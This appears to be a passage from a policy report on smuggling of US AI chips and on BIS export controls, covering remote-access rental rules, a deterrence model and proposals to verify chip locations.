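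One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager, is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant, denies knowing about the scheme and has cut ties with all three.

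BIS did inspect in December 2025. The indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, alleges that conspirators showed the Commerce Department officer dummy servers in place of real ones that were already in China. Such an inspection shows what is in a building on one day, and only if the officer can tell a working server from an empty case.

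A better opportunity came before the sale. The indictment alleges that the Southeast Asian company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. Even at the power draw of H100 servers, those chips would need about 100 megawatts, as much as one of the world's larger data centres. The server maker could have asked where that electricity would come from. But two of the defendants worked for the server maker, and gatekeeper theory assumes that a company's own staff want to keep barred buyers out.

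The Megaspeed investigation is difficult because it spans jurisdictions. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that C4ADS cites. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which Mint reports, the US Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed that Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024 over suspected diversion. Commerce requested sales records from Nvidia in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS officers inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the two departments disclosed no charges. Megaspeed says its business was legitimate and lawful.

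Singapore suspected false declarations about servers shipped from there to Malaysia. Its police found too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed such an offence, though they warned her for understating her role in the company. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the company's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, could import AI chips without a permit but has needed one since July 2025 to send them on. Malaysian officials are investigating whether any of the chips left Malaysia. Each government holds the records for one part of the route, and more than two years after the investigation began, none has publicly established where all the chips are. Some of the suspicion concerns Chinese customers who may have used the chips without moving them,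 which was often legal.

The case has also caused a dispute within the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate.

### The Bureau's resources

BIS has few people to watch this trade. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist put its annual budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. Six export control officers covered East, South and Southeast Asia, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, the agency reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers based in the United States. The White House requested $313 million for the agency for the 2026 fiscal year. BIS reports a major increase in enforcement staff during 2026, so the earlier figures probably understate its current strength.

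The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for far more than AI chips. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks for all controlled goods in the year to September 2025, spread across 73 countries, or about 25 per country. All but 54 took place after shipment. BIS also processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, and the convictions it lists include cases about firearms for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. The single buyer in the Super Micro indictment spent about 45 times BIS's enforcement budget on servers. Grunewald and Fist calculate that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three cases that journalists reported in 2024.

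Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But Cadence's $95 million penalty makes up nearly nine-tenths of the civil penalties in the 2025 figure, so the $324 million total is a poor guide to the risk a chip smuggler faces.

### When smuggling stops paying

A simple model shows how large that risk would have to be. Let *m* be the smuggler's profit and *f* the fine, both as multiples of the shipment's value, and let *p* be the chance of being caught. If the shipment gets through, the smuggler gains *m*. If officials seize it, the smuggler loses the goods, worth 1, and pays *f*. On average, smuggling pays as long as

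(1 − p) × m > p × (1 + f)

which rearranges to

p < m ÷ (m + 1 + f)

If a smuggler can resell chips for twice the purchase price, *m* is 1. The largest civil fine BIS can normally impose is twice the value of the transaction, so *f* is 2. Smuggling then stops paying once the chance of being caught exceeds 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. With a fine of four times the value, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. The table gives the threshold for other profits and for cases where the fine goes unpaid.

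| Profit as a multiple of shipment value | No fine collected | Fine of 2 times value | Fine of 4 times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% | 29% |

Higher resale prices make smuggling harder to deter. If the profit rises from one to two times the shipment's value, the threshold with the present fine goes from 25% to 40%. The government would have to raise the fine to five times the value to bring the threshold back to 25%. Controls that succeed elsewhere increase the reward for smuggling, because they make chips scarcer in China and so raise their price. Epoch thinks the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 had this effect. It cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July that year. Licensed sales of a good chip should have the opposite effect, if the Chinese government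 allows the imports.

Officials must also catch the smuggler in time to recover the goods or the profit. Otherwise the smuggler loses only the fine, and the detection rate above which smuggling becomes unprofitable is *m* ÷ *f*, the profit divided by the fine. For a profit of 1 and a fine of 2, that is 50%. Epoch's median assumption that about 25% of diversion is detected therefore does not mean that smuggling has become unprofitable. Much of the diversion Epoch counts as detected came to light in newspapers or indictments months after the chips had gone, and some of it has led to no penalty.

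The model leaves out prison, which matters to people whom the United States can arrest. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but sentences can be short. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports a term of one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The model also treats each shipment separately. A group with a 5% chance of being caught on each of 20 shipments has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, and investigators may then uncover its earlier shipments. A front company that closes after a few deals avoids much of this risk.

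### Comparing the remedies

More officers would increase the chance of catching smugglers, and larger fines would increase the cost of being caught. Suppose a smuggler can sell chips for twice their purchase price, but faces a 10% chance of losing them and being fined twice that price. The average profit is then 0.9 − 0.3, or 60% of the purchase price. Doubling the fine reduces it to 40%, while doubling the chance of being caught reduces it to 20%. Detection has the larger effect because a smuggler who is caught also loses the chips and the sale.

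Larger fines are easy to enact and give server makers and established distributors a stronger reason to investigate their customers, but they do little to deter a front company with no assets. BIS could also make more use of its existing fines. In a 2024 report, the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS treat a company as having known of a violation if the company failed to investigate clear warning signs.

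Grunewald and Fist argue that additional officers could pay for themselves, because BIS could recover the $122 million increase the White House requested through penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year. This assumes BIS can identify violators who can pay. Even so, the case for more staff is good because the budget is so small compared with the trade. Extra inspections help most if officers examine working equipment and return unannounced, since a visit the host can prepare for may only produce false reassurance. Software that reports a chip's location might eventually replace some visits.

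Officers also do not know where to look, a weakness that rewards for informants address. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced with bipartisan support in April 2025, would use money from penalties to pay people who report export violations, and would protect them from retaliation by employers. The bill follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalty and has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2011. At those rates, the reward for reporting a $100 million shipment that drew the maximum civil fine would be $20 million to $60 million, probably far more than most participants could earn from the smuggling. A scheme the size of the one in the Super Micro indictment needs brokers, warehouse workers and shippers, and any of them could report it.

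Like the fine, the reward would be weak against an empty front company, because there would be little money for the informant to share. The programme would work best against sellers with assets, or if it could also pay for tips that lead to a seizure. Rewards cannot replace officers, because BIS would need staff to follow up the tips.

Permit requirements in transit countries place the check where goods are rerouted. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025), and Malaysia began requiring permits for onward shipments that July. A smuggler who intends to lie will not apply for a permit, but shipping without one is an offence under Malaysian law, so local officers can act without relying on US jurisdiction. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes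 the seizure in June 2026 of 72 servers declared as computer components.

That shipment was worth about 0.4% of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records for the two previous years. Malaysia could learn more by registering chips when they arrive, so that officials can later ask to see them. In November 2026, BIS extended its licence requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Smugglers can respond to either measure by changing routes, and some of the shipments C4ADS traced had already gone through Vietnam or India, neither of which was among the five.

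## Can export controls reach computing power rented abroad?

A Chinese company that can rent chips abroad does not need to smuggle them. Until November 2026, a company that could not lawfully buy H100s could apparently rent thousands of them in Malaysia, because the owner kept the chips and they never went to China. The November rule requires a licence for large rentals such as these, and it gives suppliers and data-centre operators strong reasons to ask who their customers are. But a company can still split its demand among several providers, and BIS may lack the legal power to enforce parts of the rule.

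### Why renting fell outside the rules

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sent nothing to the user.

BIS narrowed the gap in October 2023 by requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. The phrase plainly covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia but, as National Law Review points out, did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought the chips itself and rented them to Chinese customers.

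In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement on cloud providers that train AI models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Exporters had to treat sales to such providers as a red flag for possible military-intelligence use or weapons of mass destruction. BIS was warning exporters to investigate, and it did not prohibit ordinary commercial rentals. The January 2026 rule on the H200 was stricter for chips inside China, requiring the buyer to screen customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register (2026). For most of 2026, BIS therefore set clearer conditions for renting out a licensed chip in Shanghai than for renting out a more powerful one in Kuala Lumpur.

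Evidence of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is limited. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. He gave no breakdown, and not all of that capacity holds AI chips.

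Even a small share of the 3 gigawatts would matter. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, excluding cooling, that much electricity could power 2.4 million of them. If Chinese companies rented only 5% of those, they would have access to 120,000, close to the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

Nvidia's behaviour also suggests the trade was substantial. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that the company cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July and told data-centre operators that more than half of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. Nvidia would have had little reason to set that condition unless some operators were close to breaking it.

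### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The rule took effect on 19 November.

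An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. The limit applies to the computing power those companies can use, so a data centre with 100,000 chips can stay below it if it rents few of them to such companies. WilmerHale interprets the rule to mean that BIS adds up the access of all such companies at the site, so two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

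It takes 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s to exceed the limit, according to National Law Review. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. But the rule limits computing power at any one moment, not the total amount of computation. DeepSeek's training took about two months, so a tenant with 757 similar chips could do the same work in a little over five months if its software ran equally well.

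An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a tenant's chips among its own connected sites. BIS counts chips together across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Morrison Foerster notes that a digital link is enough for sites to count as linked.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer from outside the restricted countries trains models for a company from one of them, takes part in that training or provides models to the company. If a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese bank, the operator has to treat the rental much as if the bank were renting the chips. Read literally, the words about providing models could also cover a European developer that licenses its own model to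 a Chinese retailer.

Export law treats a company as knowing something if the company is aware of a high probability that it is true. Before shipping, the exporter must get information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the centre's customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows it needs a licence. The presumption holds unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

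If an operator crosses the limit with chips it already has, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even if no chip moves and the current owner had no part in the original sale. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients about this.

Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies for a licence in time but has not received one by the deadline.

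BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The computing power must serve no other purpose, and the supplier must report the customer, the amount of computing power and its own checks. Any system that generates new text, images or software is ineligible. Katten warns that the rule's introduction appears to contradict the exemption, because it allows operators to serve recommender systems for 90 days and then requires a licence. The exemption is also hard to police, because an operator can switch the same chips from recommending videos to helping train a language model.

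The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips will be used. According to National Law Review (2026), exporters shipping to the American-owned recipients that BIS exempted must file monthly reports listing the parties and their parent companies, the destination, and the type and quantity of chips. When BIS decides on a licence, it considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and whether it cooperates with BIS. The United Arab Emirates gets better terms, with a presumption of approval for most shipments that need a licence. Legal 500 notes that these terms do not override the new data-centre rule.

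BIS also announced that, in its view, the October 2023 rule has always treated chips as "for" a Chinese company if that company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size, so it can apply to a data centre well below the 12 million limit.

### A Malaysian example

Suppose a Malaysian company installed 5,000 H100s before the rule took effect and rents 600 of them to a firm with a Chinese parent:

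600 × 15,832 = 9.5 million TPP

This is below the limit, and the tenant uses only 12% of the data centre, so the operator does not need a licence. In 2027 the tenant asks for 900 chips:

900 × 15,832 = 14.2 million TPP

The operator must now get permission from BIS before it provides the 758th chip. The company that sold it the servers needed a licence for that sale only if it knew, when it shipped them, that the operator would rent out 900 chips this way. Once the seller learns of the larger rental, it needs a licence under the data-centre rule for any more servers it sends to the site.

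The result changes with the date, the purpose and the connection between sites:

| Chips rented to the Chinese-owned firm | Aggregate TPP | Does the operator need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 9.5 million | No |
| 900, starting in 2027 | 14.2 million | Yes, before it exceeds the limit |
| 900, since before 19 November 2026 | 14.2 million | Yes, by 17 February 2027 |
| 600 here and 300 at a linked site | 14.2 million | Yes |
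| 600 here and 300 at an unlinked competitor | 9.5 million and 4.7 million | No |
| 900, only for product recommendations | 14.2 million | Probably not, if the supplier reports it |
| 2,600, or 52% of the data centre | 41.2 million | Yes, and BIS would also apply its 2023 rule |

If the Malaysian company buys more H100s, its supplier needs a licence to ship them to Malaysia, even if the data centre has no Chinese tenants. The supplier would not need that licence if the operator were American-owned, but WilmerHale finds no exception for American companies in the data-centre rule.

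### Who can see inside a data centre?

A server supplier knows what it sold and where it delivered the goods. The operator knows much more because it assigns the chips, counts the hours and collects the rent, but it may not know who owns the tenant or who will use the finished model. The tenant knows both but has a reason to hide them if it would need a licence.

The presumption of knowledge reduces the legal advantage of asking few questions. A supplier now has to ask, and an operator that refuses to answer may lose its supply of chips, so both companies have a reason to screen customers. However, the presumption does not prevent convincing lies. If a front company shows an operator false ownership papers and the operator passes them on in good faith, the supplier may have no reason to doubt them.

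Katten advises operators to identify the people who ultimately own each customer, obtain written statements about how it will use the chips, and add up the computing power of related customers across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that ban use by restricted companies and resale to them, and that let the operator inspect the arrangement and cut off service. Resale is the hardest part to check. If a tenant rents 2,000 chips and sublets them by the hour, the operator sees only the tenant, though there may be hundreds of customers.

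Governments know less than operators do about who rents computing power. The monthly reports to BIS cover shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries, not the rental contracts that follow. Malaysia's planned disclosures of chip imports and power use could expose an undeclared site or missing chips, but data on power use does not show who the tenants are.

### Splitting demand among providers

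A Chinese company that wants 3,000 H100s could rent 750 from each of four unrelated providers. Each would supply 11.9 million TPP, just below the limit, so none would need a licence under the data-centre rule.

Whether this helps the company depends on the work. Training one large model across distant sites is slow because the chips must exchange so much data. Connecting the sites might also make them "linked" and bring all four providers under the rule. But running a finished model is easy to split, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users. Small experiments are also easy to split, as is the stage of reinforcement learning in which the model generates trial answers. The rule therefore restricts large training runs more than other uses.

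Better methods of distributed training would weaken even that restriction. A tenant can use its own software to connect chips from competing providers, and the providers may not notice. To detect this, BIS would have to add up a company's rentals across all providers, but it has no general system for reporting rentals below the limit.

The company could also rent in the United States. According to National Law Review, the new rule does not apply to chips in an American data centre because they have not left the country. American authorities can inspect such a site and prosecute its operator far more easily than they could abroad. But a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies gives them a reason to rent in the United States instead, where they can rent more than the foreign limit without this licence.

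### Can BIS punish a foreign operator?

A fine means little to an operator with no American assets, so BIS's stronger threat is to cut off future supplies. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) identifies two such measures against the foreign companies involved, Entity List designations and temporary export bans. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may also consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status for the whole country.

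These penalties should deter an established cloud company, which needs new chips every few years and has many customers to lose. A company created to serve one Chinese tenant has less to fear. Once it has its chips, it can ignore the rule and keep renting them out until they wear out or become obsolete. BIS can block its next order, but the owners may have planned to close the company before it needs more chips.

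Measures against a whole country would be harder for its government to ignore, but they would also hurt companies that obey the rule. The United States would have to be willing to damage its trade with Singapore, for example, over the conduct of a few data centres. A licence requirement for chips is a more credible threat, because BIS has already imposed one on the five countries and can extend it to others.

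Operators may also face pressure from China, whose 2026 decrees on foreign sanctions pose the same problem for them as for ASML. An operator that sells services or has assets in China might have to violate either the export controls or the decrees.

### Does BIS have the legal authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of items. The case for the new rule is that it still regulates items. BIS has long restricted shipments based on how the recipient would use the items, and here the restricted use is running a data centre for certain customers. The rule's text calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to a TechCrunch quotation relayed by The Vanguard USA.

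WilmerHale doubts that this covers the whole rule, which in its view appears to regulate the service of remote access as well as the chips. BIS's case is strongest when an exporter ships new servers to a data centre that it knows serves Chinese companies. It is weaker when an operator gives an existing tenant more chips, since BIS must then treat a change in a rental contract as a transfer. The 90-day deadline has the weakest basis, because an operator that continues an old contract ships nothing and makes no changes. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which prohibition the required licence would lift.

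The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the dispute about future rentals by extending the 2018 Act to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 (VOA, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*), by a majority that Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* describes as overwhelming. But it has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

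BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the additional power. Critics can ask why it would seek authority it already had. The government can reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power to avoid litigation, but BIS had previously told companies that computing services fell outside its rules, which weakens that reply.

The same history is a bigger problem for BIS's reading of the 2023 rule. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's claim that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips sent to Chinese companies as recipients or end users. On this view, some operators have broken the law for three years by renting most of their capacity to Chinese tenants. BIS urges companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements contestable. An operator that relied on the earlier advice could argue that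 it had no fair warning, but by reporting itself, it may admit to something that a court would have found lawful.

A court may not decide these questions soon. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, so a company would probably have to bring a constitutional claim, argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, or wait to contest a penalty.

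BIS has also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the announcement as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule at all. BIS may not have wanted the rule that it must now interpret and apply in licence decisions, although that does not make the rule invalid.

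### The case for leaving rentals open

An alternative policy would let Chinese companies rent American chips and use the rentals to watch those companies. The operator of a data centre in Johor can monitor how its chips are used and cut off a dangerous tenant, whereas the United States has no control over a chip smuggled to Shenzhen. The rent also helps pay for American chips, and it provides income to American cloud companies when they own the data centre.

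Closing the rental market could also increase smuggling. National Law Review points out that a data centre had little reason to divert chips to China when it could apparently sell computing time there lawfully. If Chinese companies lose that option, they may pay more for smuggled chips.

Evidence from 2024 and 2025 weakens this argument. Rentals were largely unrestricted in both years, yet the median estimates of smuggling were well over 100,000 chips a year. Some buyers evidently wanted chips in China even though they could rent abroad, perhaps because the US government could end a rental at any time. Smuggling might have been greater without legal rentals, but they did not come close to eliminating it.

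Cutting off service also works better against some uses of rented chips than others. A Chinese company that runs its chatbot on them can no longer do so once the operator cuts it off. But if the company has already trained a model and copied the weights, it loses only the chance to train another one there. To stop the first model, somebody must recognise a problem during training. The operator usually has little reason to look for one, because acting on it would mean losing a paying tenant.

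John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years. He has a strong case if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, since a rented H100 provides as much of it as an owned one. Data-centre operators could lose revenue, but this is a weak objection when other customers are waiting for chips and can replace the Chinese tenants. The objection is stronger if data centres have spare capacity.

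Visibility is a better argument for supervised rentals than for the market as it existed before November. BIS could license some tenants on condition that the operator reports their computing power, prevents subletting and keeps the ability to cut them off. Its case-by-case policy allows this, although Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what factors it will consider.

### Comments and responses

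BIS is accepting comments for 60 days. Legal 500 gives the deadline as 18 January 2027, while Morrison Foerster gives 19 January, probably because the 18th is a federal holiday. The rule applies in the meantime, and BIS can revise it after reading the comments. Morrison Foerster expects the size of the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues for the industry. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a law-firm commentary of 3 December, describes the provisions as BIS released them. No amendment or lawsuit was publicly known by then.

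China objected the day after the announcement. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Restricting rare earth exports is one possibility, according to Tom's Hardware, because a truce over such restrictions expires on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before operators must have their licences.

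## Can tracking the chips close the gap?

BIS struggles to find diverted chips partly because few owners have to show where their chips are after delivery. A tracking requirement could make smuggling new chips much riskier. It would do less about chips already abroad, and it would not reveal who uses a chip over a network.

### Four ways to locate a chip

A registry lists each chip by serial number, with its owner and location. The manufacturer makes the first entry at the factory, and each later seller has to record their own transfer. The registry shows who last accepted responsibility for a chip, but a smuggler can move the chip without updating the entry.

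An inspection can test the entry. Government officers or the exporter's auditors visit the site, and the owner has to let them in and produce the chips. As the Super Micro charges suggest, a visit proves little unless the inspectors arrive unannounced and check the identity of working chips. A registry makes this cheaper, because a sample is enough. Suppose a site should have 10,000 chips and 500 have gone. If an inspector asks to see 60 chips, chosen at random by serial number, the chance of finding at least one missing is

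1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95, or 95%

Video inspections cost less, but the owner can stage them or use AI to fake the pictures, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

A third method is a declaration, in which the owner states in writing where the chips are. This costs almost nothing, but it doesn't prove the chips are there. Prosecutors could charge an owner who lied with making a false statement, though that threat would do little to deter a front company.

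Finally, the chip can send a signal. The chipmaker has to supply the software or hardware, and the owner has to keep the chip running and connected. The signal can show that a particular chip was near a particular place at a given time, and a dummy server could not send a valid one. But a chip in a crate or warehouse sends nothing, so IAPS suggests using signals as a first check and inspecting sites where something looks wrong.

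In a less intrusive variant, neighbouring systems regularly check that they are still together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that this can reveal a missing machine without disclosing where the others are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

### What the speed of light can prove

A chip's location signal can rely on the time a message takes to travel. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how this works. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server times the exchange. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

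greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, the results would be:

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance by fibre | Could the chip be in mainland China or Hainan? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | No |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | Yes, in the far south, but not in Shenzhen |
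| 50 ms | 5,000 km | Yes, almost anywhere |

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection.

Network delay widens the bound even when the owner is honest. Cables rarely follow a straight line, and routers and the chip take time to process the message. Suppose a chip is 400 km from the server, the cable between them is 600 km long, and processing adds 4 milliseconds. The message spends 6 milliseconds in the cable, so the round trip takes 10 milliseconds and the server can conclude only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Each additional millisecond adds 100 km to the bound.

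This precision is good enough for Singapore or southern Malaysia, which are almost 2,000 km from Hainan, but it may not be for northern Vietnam. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need to receive the chip's reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including processing time, to rule out a site in China. Regulators should also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,500 km.

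The proof also depends on the secret key that identifies the chip. If smugglers could extract the key, a computer in Malaysia could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* nevertheless considers timing harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

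That estimate probably doesn't include the work of investigating chips that stop responding. If such a system covered a million chips and 0.1% stopped responding each month because of faults or maintenance, officials would have to distinguish those 1,000 cases from actual violations every month.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 in March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters cited a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

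The March version would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Commerce would choose among them, and a single mechanism would satisfy the requirement.

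In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) compares the deadlines with those in the original bill. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes the relevant passages.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failures | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment |
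| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the bill became law on these terms in December 2026, basic mechanisms might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones not until December 2030, though the Commerce Department could act sooner.

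The reporting rule would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot rule out that a chip has gone to a barred destination. They would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Companies would also have to report signs of tampering, including attempts to disable or deceive the mechanism.

Rehman identifies two further weaknesses. The text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, and it allows Commerce to keep a registry of exported chips and their users but does not require one. The lack of a required registry matters more, because without a record of where each chip should be, inspectors cannot draw a sample, and officials may not notice that a chip has moved from Malaysia to a warehouse in Thailand on its way to China.

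The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. If those ten people also had to handle the 1,000 innocent alarms in the example above, each would have 100 a month. The office predicts only small costs for businesses, but that prediction covers companies without licences, which would have to supply information on request. It leaves out the cost of tracking required as a condition of a licence, because nobody is entitled to a licence.

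On 4 December the Act was still awaiting passage with the defence bill, and its final text was not public. Eastland reports that the Act would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on chips sent abroad. If the final text keeps the word "or", Commerce could satisfy the law with audits alone. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the three chip bills with legislators but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

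### Was tracking really untested?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, recalled in an interview with MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

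Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone is weak evidence, but existing technology supports it. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, and in December 2025 Nvidia unveiled its own software for locating chips. The industry's "untested" objection is stronger if it means that nobody has run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) cites a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that signals are the cheapest of the bill's options.

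Nvidia calls its software Fleet Intelligence. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends data on the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) explains that operators use the software to monitor workload, temperature, power use and faults, and that the time a message takes to reach Nvidia's servers can indicate which country a chip is in.

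Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory in two steps. In early November 2026, it reportedly began requiring new cloud partners in Southeast Asia to enrol. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which gives them a reason to agree. On 30 November, the week its chief executive testified to Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be.

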